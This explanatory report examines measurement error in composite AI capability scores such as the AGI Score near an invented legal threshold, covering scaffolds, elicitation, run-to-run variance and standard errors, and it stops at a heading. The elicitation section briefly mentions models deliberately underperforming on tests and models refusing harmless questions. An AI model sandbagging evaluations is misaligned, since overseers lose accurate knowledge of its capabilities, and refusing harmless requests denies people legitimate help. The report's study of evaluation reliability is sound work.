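# Measurement error and grading judgment when a composite AI capability score sits near a legal threshold

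## What a composite capability score measures and why it comes with an error

A composite capability score is a single number that adds or averages an AI model's results on many different tests. Researchers and companies use such scores to compare models and track progress. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, publishes one that averages ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A legislature could also write a composite score into law by setting a fixed threshold, which lawyers call a bright line. Any developer whose model reached that threshold would take on legal duties, such as hiring an outside auditor or delaying a release.

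The score comes with an error, so testers who run the same model through the same tests twice will usually get slightly different totals. The difference matters only when the model scores close to the legal threshold, where a point or two can determine whether the law applies.

### How the AGI Score works

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI with something like the breadth of a human mind. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (October 2025), defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper proposes tests based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from the results of human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of those into narrower ones.

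The AGI Score is the sum of a model's scores on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the same calculation as an arithmetic mean, which is equivalent because adding ten scores out of 10 gives the same result as averaging ten scores out of 100. Each ability has components worth 1 to 6 points, and a model earns many of these points by reaching a set mark on a particular test.

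OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are the two models with published scores. In the current version their points fall as follows.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
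| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned habits do not solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, voice, music | 0 | 6 |
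| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than its predecessor, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories. GPT-5's total of 57 shows none of this, as the score's inventors acknowledge. They warn that a system could reach 90% with a zero for memory storage, and that it would then have a form of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. They recommend publishing the ten separate results along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, goes further and asks whether a system that cannot retain information between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere.

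A model could be dangerous in one respect even with a modest AGI Score, which gives lawmakers another reason to worry about what the total measures. The same paper describes several kinds of dangerous AI, including one that could run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen, and says that such systems may arrive before or after AGI. Whether the score measures the right thing is a separate problem from measurement error, which would remain even if everyone agreed that these ten abilities were the right ones.

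### The point that GPT-5 lost

When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* announced the score in October 2025, it gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. The December 2025 version still gives GPT-4 27% but lowers GPT-5 to 57%. The model was the same, but the authors had changed their figure.

It is unclear which component changed. The ten results in the December version add up to 57, as the table shows. The newsletter and the project's website report only the new total, without identifying the ability that lost a point or giving a reason. Someone may have regraded a component or simply corrected a sum. The smallest components in the battery are worth one point, so a single changed verdict would be enough to explain the difference.

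It is proper for a research group to correct its work, and the difference between 57 and 58 has no consequences at this level. But both figures are now in circulation (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* cites the 58), and if a law referred to "the AGI Score" without naming a version, a developer would have to guess which one counted. Other composites change more between versions. For version 4.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered with three less familiar ones, so the same score means something different under the new version.

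As of August 2026, the project's website also gave no score for any model after GPT-5. Anyone who wants to know how close a newer model is to a threshold on this scale would have to run the tests on that model and grade them.

### Why a legislator might want one number anyway

Most legal duties either apply or don't. A company either needs an audit before release or does not, and it wants to know early enough to arrange one. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that regulatory triggers and contractual rights tied to AGI depend on a yes-or-no verdict about whether it has arrived. A score with a fixed threshold supplies such a verdict. Forecasters like fixed thresholds for a similar reason. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the AGI Score, put the chance of some system scoring 95 or more at 50%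 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

A capability score seems to address some of the complaints about the alternatives. Two of these complaints appear in Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*, an account of state bills from September 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill aimed at large developers partly because small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the bill that followed was "untethered to measurable standards". A capability score provides a measurable standard based on what a model can do, whatever its size. But Lekas was arguing against regulation, and might object to a numerical trigger too.

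Drawing on sociologists who study measurement, Aguilera Briones argues that people trust numbers because the judgments behind them are hidden, even from those who would dispute those judgments if they were stated openly. The preprint therefore assesses definitions of AGI on five separate criteria and computes no composite score. This is a single author's conceptual argument, and no experiment supports it. Still, it applies fairly well to the AGI Score, because a reader who sees "57%" cannot tell which points were easy to award and which were close calls.

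### Whether any law uses such a score

No known law, bill or contract uses the AGI Score, or any other composite capability score, as a legal trigger. The evidence for this is limited because it comes mainly from news coverage of American bills in 2025 and 2026 rather than from the statutory texts, and it excludes European law and nearly all private contracts.

The American bills use other criteria. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a House bill that would require audits of AI developers based on their revenue and resources. The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", a test that relies on judgment rather than a score.

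The numerical thresholds that do appear are for casualties and dollars. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would let a judge halt a model that posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. The California bill that Homeland Security Newswire described used 50 deaths or $1 billion. The New York bill, as lawmakers approved it in June 2025, used 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion. The best-known private threshold is also financial. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that OpenAI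 and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit.

A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer. In September 2026 they announced that they would seek a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence", and according to a summary quoted by WLRN, their bill covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That wording is very close to the definition of AGI behind the AGI Score, although Hendrycks and his co-authors reserve the word "superintelligence" for something well beyond AGI. The summary contains no test, so if Congress passed such a ban, an official would have to decide when a real system matched human performance, and it would be tempting to use a ready-made percentage. A composite score could therefore enter the law through an agency's guidance without any legislator having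 voted for a number.

### An invented statute with its line at 80

Suppose a legislature passed a statute whose only rule is that a developer's duties begin when its model has an AGI Score of 80 or more. The statute, models and test results in this example are invented.

GPT-5, at 57, would be 23 points short of the threshold. It could gain all 23 without learning to store a single memory, since it has 33 points still to gain on the other nine abilities. It is also too far below the threshold for any plausible measurement error to matter. Error matters more for models in the high seventies and low eighties, and a few terms from statistics help in discussing them.

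An administration is one complete run of all the tests on one model. A model's *true score* is the average it would get over a great many independent administrations under the same specification, meaning the same prompts, tools and grading rules. If a thousand administrations average 78, the true score is very close to 78. Testers can't observe the true score directly and have only the results of a few administrations. The true score also depends on the specification, so the same model with different tools has a different true score, and neither is the model's one real score.

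The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score. With a standard error of 2, a model whose true score is 78 will mostly come out between 76 and 80, and now and then at 74 or 82. An *uncertainty band* turns this round. It starts from the measured score and gives the range of true scores that the evidence leaves plausible, at a stated level of confidence. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a 95% band extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so a measured 79 with a standard error of 2 gives

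79 ± 1.96 × 2, or roughly 75 to 83.

That band contains 80, and a model in this position is *straddling* the line. A model that scored 70 with the same standard error would have a band of about 66 to 74 and would not straddle it.

If the authority acts on the measured score alone, it can make two kinds of mistake. A *false trigger* applies the duties to a model whose true score is below the line, as when a model with a true score of 78 measures 81. A *missed trigger* exempts a model whose true score is at or above the line, as when a true 82 measures 79. The chance of either mistake depends almost entirely on how far the true score is from the line. With a standard error of 2, a model with a true score of 78 will measure 80 or more about one time in six. At a true score of 76 the chance drops to about one in forty, and at 70 it is close to zero. A model whose true score is exactly 80 will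 fall short of the line in about half of its tests. Whether the two mistakes are equally bad is a policy question. Aguilera Briones observes that a definition meant to trigger protective action early can reasonably tolerate false positives, while one meant to deliver a settled verdict cannot.

The standard error of 2 is invented, because the published tables for the AGI Score give whole points and no error. Reynolds notes that under this framework systems are "tested once and scored". A single total can't show how much the result of a second test would differ. A revision lowered GPT-5's score by one point. Had the model stood at 80 in October 2025 and lost that point by December, its developer's duties under the invented statute would have lapsed even though the model itself had not changed.

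Error in a composite score has four sources. The first is chance, since a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The second is the set-up, which includes the wording of the prompts and the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries. The third is elicitation, the work testers do to bring out the model's best performance. The fourth is grading, because people must judge the open-ended answers and, as the score's creators accept, may judge them differently. Repeating the tests averages out the chance variation, but the other three sources can push every run in the same direction. The scores from a hundred runs could then agree closely and all be lower than the model's true capability.

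## Fixing the prompt, the scaffold and the elicitation effort before testing

To take a test, a language model needs software to pass it the questions, store its earlier answers, run any tools it calls and end the session. A capability score therefore describes a model in a particular configuration. Testers have to settle that configuration before they start, because anyone who can choose it after seeing the results may be able to decide which side of a legal threshold the model falls on.

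### What the specification has to cover

Under the invented statute, testers would need to write at least these settings into the specification.

| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, and whose servers run it |
| Reasoning mode | How long the model may work on a problem before it answers |
| Prompt | The full wording of the instructions, with any worked examples |
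| Tools | Whether the model can search the web, run code or use other software |
| Memory | What carries over from one question or session to the next |
| Retries | How many attempts the model gets, and which one counts |
| Budget | The limit on money and on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes |
| Computing resources | The processors, working memory and time for any programs the model runs |

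Hendrycks and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 57 in "Auto" mode, a ChatGPT setting in which software decides how much reasoning each question needs. Another mode could have raised or lowered the total. Longer reasoning might have earned some of the three points that GPT-5 missed on new problems. But Hendrycks and colleagues also note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in "thinking" mode, which could have lowered its score on the speed tests.

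The choice of servers can have a large effect on a model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran several downloadable models through different hosting companies. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the hosting company as the largest source of variation in scores for such models. Some hosts cut answers short. In one case, an instruction about reasoning effort never reached Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. On a customer-service benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the generic one that most testers use.

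Configurations also become hard to recreate. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR could re-estimate its earlier results for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed significant changes to their scaffolds. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but a developer contesting an old score would still need someone to have kept both the model and the software.

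A specification written before testing can also be pre-registered, which means filing the plan before collecting the data, as is done in medical trials. This keeps evaluators from trying several configurations and reporting only the one with the most convenient result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

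On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds and runs AI benchmarks, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and their score depends partly on how many moves they need compared with human players. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

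ARC Prize calls a scaffold a harness. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry its thinking from one move to the next only in the notes it writes and keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing long sessions. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew long (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

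| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

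Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may explain some oddities, such as the Standard score being higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the two columns, because the worst Provider Adapter result is 34 points above the best Standard one. The adapter also cost less at every effort level.

The same policy also caps a run at $10,000 and allows no exceptions, yet all twelve results cost more than that. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, every run would have ended early and the scores might have been lower. A legal specification would need a budget that testers keep to.

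ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because every provider's model uses the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the harness used for each.

ARC Prize's older reason for keeping custom scaffolds off its leaderboard was that it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system around it, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is a good reason to exclude scaffolds that contain strategies for particular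 games, but a much weaker reason to exclude the Provider Adapter, whose two features are general and also used in OpenAI's products.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

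People soon confused results from the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated, meaning the model had reached its ceiling. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That gain is still large, but it is 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

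A composite score would dilute a swing like this if only one of its tests were sensitive to the harness. In the AGI Score, solving unfamiliar puzzles accounts for just a few of the 100 points. But a rule about what the model may remember applies to every test, so it could affect many components at once.

### How much prompts, scaffolds and computing resources matter

Prompt wording now matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI gave one of OpenAI's open models the same 198 multiple-choice science questions with different prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Epoch says prompts had larger effects on earlier models, so older studies of prompt formatting are a poor guide to current models.

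Scaffolds matter more, especially on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects further cases, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a harder version of the benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The largest swing it lists for a single model was nearly 48 points, on a cut-down version of SWE-bench Verified.

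*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, suggests that the effect of scaffolds on scores has shrunk as models have improved. Depending on the scaffold, the older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on coding tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But that last range pools two models, and a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to gain. The 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 on the harder benchmark suggests that scaffolds still matter on difficult tasks, and a model near a legal threshold would gain or lose its last points on those tasks.

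METR tested whether AI companies' own products get more out of a model than its simple scaffolds do, as sceptics had suggested, and found no evidence of this. One of its usual scaffolds lets the model act, see the result and act again, and the other generates several possible actions and picks the best. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the products with these scaffolds by time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can handle. Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples of the results, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The researcher raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case it had run out, but the result barely changed.

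One explanation is that companies design these products for a person who checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR also concedes that its versions of the two products were unpolished.

These findings can be reconciled, because a scaffold seems to matter a great deal when it lacks something the task requires, such as a memory of the last move, and much less when both scaffolds are competent. In the survey's example of the second situation, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

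Some of the reported swings in score are partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15. Another model's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of 2 tasks, when it was rerun with nothing changed. Only repeated runs can separate the scaffold's effect from chance.

Changing the scaffold can change how models rank as well as their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on which models are better, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another that uses live websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.577. Even so, testers who have shown that the scaffold hardly affects one component of a composite score can't assume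 the same of the others.

The computer that runs the test also affects the score. The most careful measurement of this effect comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic began the study after its scores on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark's designers recommend an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

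Anthropic's engineers then ran the whole benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that level, technical failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the model began to succeed with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software. This works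 with generous memory, but when memory is tight the task crashes before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and pass under either memory limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found that quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points until the set-ups are known to match. It also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it has not measured this formally.

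Anthropic's remedy is to give each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off, set so that scores at the two limits differ by no more than chance would explain. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0 and also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. Resource effects are therefore among the easier effects to control, provided that someone calibrates the limits first.

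Nobody has measured how much any of this would move an AGI Score. Many of the points depend on reaching a set mark, so a 6-point shift on one test could change nothing, or it could gain or lose the whole component.

### Whether an external memory counts as the model's own

GPT-5 earned none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage. Four of those points are for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. The sample questions are everyday requests, such as summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared yesterday or repeating a grocery list.

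A scaffold could answer many of these questions without any change to the model. It would save each conversation to a file, search the file when a question came in, and paste the relevant passage into the prompt. The user would get the grocery list, but whether the model should get the points depends on what the tester thinks the question is meant to measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions" and which use strengths in one area to compensate for weaknesses in another. One example is giving a model a very long context (all the text it can take in at once) to make up for its inability to store memories. Another is attaching a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They say both can create a false impression of general ability.

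They do appear to accept some additions to the original model, though. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Such a module would apparently earn the points, while a very long prompt would not. Many commercial memory features fall somewhere between the two. For example, a product that writes a short profile of each user and inserts it into every new conversation retains some information without the model itself learning anything.

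Their objections to the first workaround, long contexts, are practical. They say long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material. A tester can check all of these problems. If the memory questions came after a month of conversations instead of a day, a weak external memory would fail, and a pass would remove most of the objection. Their objection to the second workaround, search, is closer to one of principle. They argue that looking up facts in a database, however well it works, is no substitute for memory that is integrated with the rest of the mind.

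A further 4 points depend on recalling facts without inventing them, and GPT-5 also scored zero on these. It might earn some or all of them if a search tool counted as part of the model, so as many as 14 points in total could depend on the rules about tool use.

A hypothetical model scores 74 with no external help. A search tool earns it the 4 points for accurate recall, and a file of past conversations earns it the 4 points for linking new information, raising its score to 82. With a standard error of 2, the 95% band is roughly 70 to 78 without the tools and 78 to 86 with them. Repeating the tests would narrow each band but would not remove the 8-point difference, because the two scores measure different systems.

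Both answers are defensible. The AGI Score adapts tests designed for people, who normally can't bring a notebook or a search engine. ARC Prize took a similar view when it also tested Astra in a set-up where the model could write and run its own code. Because the human players had no such tools, it regards the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But a legislature concerned with what AI systems do in the world has little reason to care where the memory is stored, since a system that keeps track of a months-long project through a file is still keeping track of it. The worst option is to leave the point open, because the person running the test would then settle it, perhaps without noticing.

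### Why tests tend to underestimate ability

Solving a hard problem honestly shows that a model has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have been held back by a confusing prompt, a missing tool or an early cut-off. Errors in elicitation therefore mostly push scores down. A model may also underperform on purpose, which a test would record as inability.

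Some errors push scores up instead. A model may have seen the answers in training or may find them on the web during the test, and a faulty grading program can pass a wrong solution. Testers have to look for these errors as well.

A test with weak elicitation can greatly underestimate a model's performance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists several ways to draw out more of it: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the institute, cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. The institute's checklist for its own staff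 covers running pilot studies, setting a proper baseline and fixing glaring failures. The institute acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often don't transfer from one model to another.

METR's (2024) example guidelines set out a more detailed procedure, meant to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work without the testers having to do all of it. They divide failures by how easily someone could fix them. A *spurious* failure has a simple remedy that would work on nearly any task, as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model refuses a request on ethical grounds. A *real* failure has no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. A *trade-off* has a remedy that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, having a model check every step reduces mistakes but may make it run out of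 tokens.

Testers begin with a set of practice tasks. They read the records of failed attempts, fix the main causes and try again. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major causes of failure or fixed the top five and seen new kinds appear. Then they run the real test. If a spurious failure occurs there, they fix it and rerun the task or count the attempt as a success, but they still score real failures as failures.

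The procedure could determine the outcome of a case under the invented statute. Suppose a model scores 77, and the records show that it lost 2 points when a tool crashed and 2 more by refusing harmless questions. Fixing these faults might raise its score to 81. The 4 points are a rough estimate of the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what the first test recorded and what the model could readily do.

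METR asks testers to declare afterwards that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they added is large enough. It suggests checking these declarations later, by asking another team to beat the score or by seeing how the model performs in future. It doesn't ask for proof that no improvement exists, because another team could try a hundred strategies and find one that works within a week. METR called its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

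The procedure is designed to favour higher scores. Testers may not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total, and they need specific evidence before they exclude a task because the model seems to have memorised it. That makes sense if underestimating a dangerous model is the worse mistake. A developer whose model's score rose from 77 to 81 because of four repaired points would probably want to dispute each repair.

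Searching for the best configuration can also inflate a score by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 78 in each of ten configurations, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2. The highest of the ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, or roughly 81, so a model below the threshold could appear to be above it. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the configuration on practice tasks and taking the score from a fresh test.

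### Which configuration the law should use

A statute could name a standard configuration, the best one that testers can find, or the one that users get.

Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models. It is cheap and treats developers alike, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Developers would also know in advance how the authority would test their models, which matters when a legal duty depends on the result. However, a uniform set-up can understate one model's capability more than another's, as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.6 Sol. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing through several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the underlying model, which would reduce the problem at some extra cost.

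A standard also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch "significantly upgraded" its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026. A legal standard would need a rule for such changes, and Terminal-Bench has one that a regulator could copy. The first part of its version number changes when testers must rerun everything, for example after a change to the tools or resources. The second part changes when they need only regrade the old answers, and the third when the old scores remain valid.

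METR argues for testing a model in its best configuration, because someone might steal the model, modify it, or find a prompt that the developer never tried. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and determined elicitation makes that harder to hide. If a statute is meant to catch dangerous models early, it should measure the capability found this way. But the best configuration found depends on who is looking and how much they can spend, so two honest teams could report scores of 77 and 83. The only practical standard is the best configuration found within a stated budget and under a stated stopping rule, and someone has to pay for the search.

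OpenAI favours tests that match the settings in its own products, since people use those systems. Epoch also thinks testers need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the most advanced systems can do. Testing with product settings suits a law about products on sale, but works badly for a model that a company uses only internally, which has no public configuration. It also gives the developer control of the settings. A company could release a model with memory switched off, get a score of 76 for it, and switch memory on a month later. The statute would therefore have to require a new test after every important change.

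For a duty such as an outside audit, testing the best configuration within a fixed budget seems most defensible, because the law would otherwise not cover models that could reach the threshold with a simple change of settings. Testers could also run a standard configuration for comparison, much as ARC Prize now publishes two results, but the statute has to specify which result decides whether the duty applies.

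Legislators would then need to reconsider the threshold. GPT-5's score of 57 came from "Auto" mode, which is close to what an ordinary user gets. A legislator who chose 80 with that score in mind was thinking of scores from the ordinary product. If testers then searched for the best configuration, many models would score higher, and the law would apply to more of them at the same threshold.

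## Repeating the runs and calculating the standard error

Once testers have fixed the configuration, they can repeat the same tests to measure how much the score varies by chance, and average the results to reduce that error. How much this helps under a statute depends on whether the law is about a particular list of questions or the ability those questions are meant to measure.

### Why identical runs give different results

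A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical runs should produce identical text.

In practice, repeated runs still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute the remaining differences largely to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round off long decimals, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups and splits its work. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Tools also add variation, since a program might time out in one run and finish in the next.

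Small differences matter most in long tasks, because the model bases each new token on everything before it. With DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, another open model, Qwen3-32B, tried to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then a slight difference in phrasing led the model to search a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. It put the new code in the wrong place after the narrow search and solved the task after the broad one.

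### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and his co-authors tested three open models on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of one run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce it. These models are weaker than those a statute would target, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a regulator would see.

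*AgentLens* (2026) found a smaller spread on a coding benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, averaged 67.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Most of that variation came from whether the model finished the task, not from changes in its quality scores. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

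Scores on single tasks vary far more between runs than total scores do. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times, with Claude Code as its scaffold, on 107 planning and optimisation problems. The model solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. Much of this variation averages out in a test with hundreds of tasks but not in a component with ten long ones, and long tasks tend to be the most expensive to repeat.

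### The standard error of a pass rate

For a test with right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of answers the model gets right and *n* is the number of questions. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single answer, meaning its average squared distance from the mean. It is largest when the model gets half the answers right and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

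*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula and the two extensions below, all adapted from standard methods in other sciences. Miller, who works at Anthropic, criticizes AI researchers for usually reporting the highest number without asking whether chance could explain it.

Suppose that one component of the AGI Score has 200 questions and an *item cut score* of 85%, meaning that a model must get 170 right to earn the component's points. For a model that gets 85% right, the standard error is

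√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

A model whose true rate is exactly 85% will therefore pass about half the time. A model with a true rate of 82% will pass about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 88% will fail about one time in twelve. If the component is worth 4 points, awarded all or nothing, the total score changes by 4 points each time the result switches between pass and fail.

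An authority might want stronger evidence than a bare pass. Say it wants a result of 87% to count as proof that the true rate is above 85%, with at most a 5% chance of reaching that conclusion about a model that is only at 85%. The two-point margin then has to equal 1.645 standard errors, the one-sided 95% value for a bell curve. This requires

n = 1.645² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.02² ≈ 860 questions.

With only 200 questions, the model would have to score just over 89%.

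Even with 860 questions, a model whose true rate is 87% would score below 87% in about half of its tests, and those tests would fail to show the margin. Raising its chance of showing the margin to 80% takes about 1,900 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions for a related problem, detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

### Separating question variance from run variance

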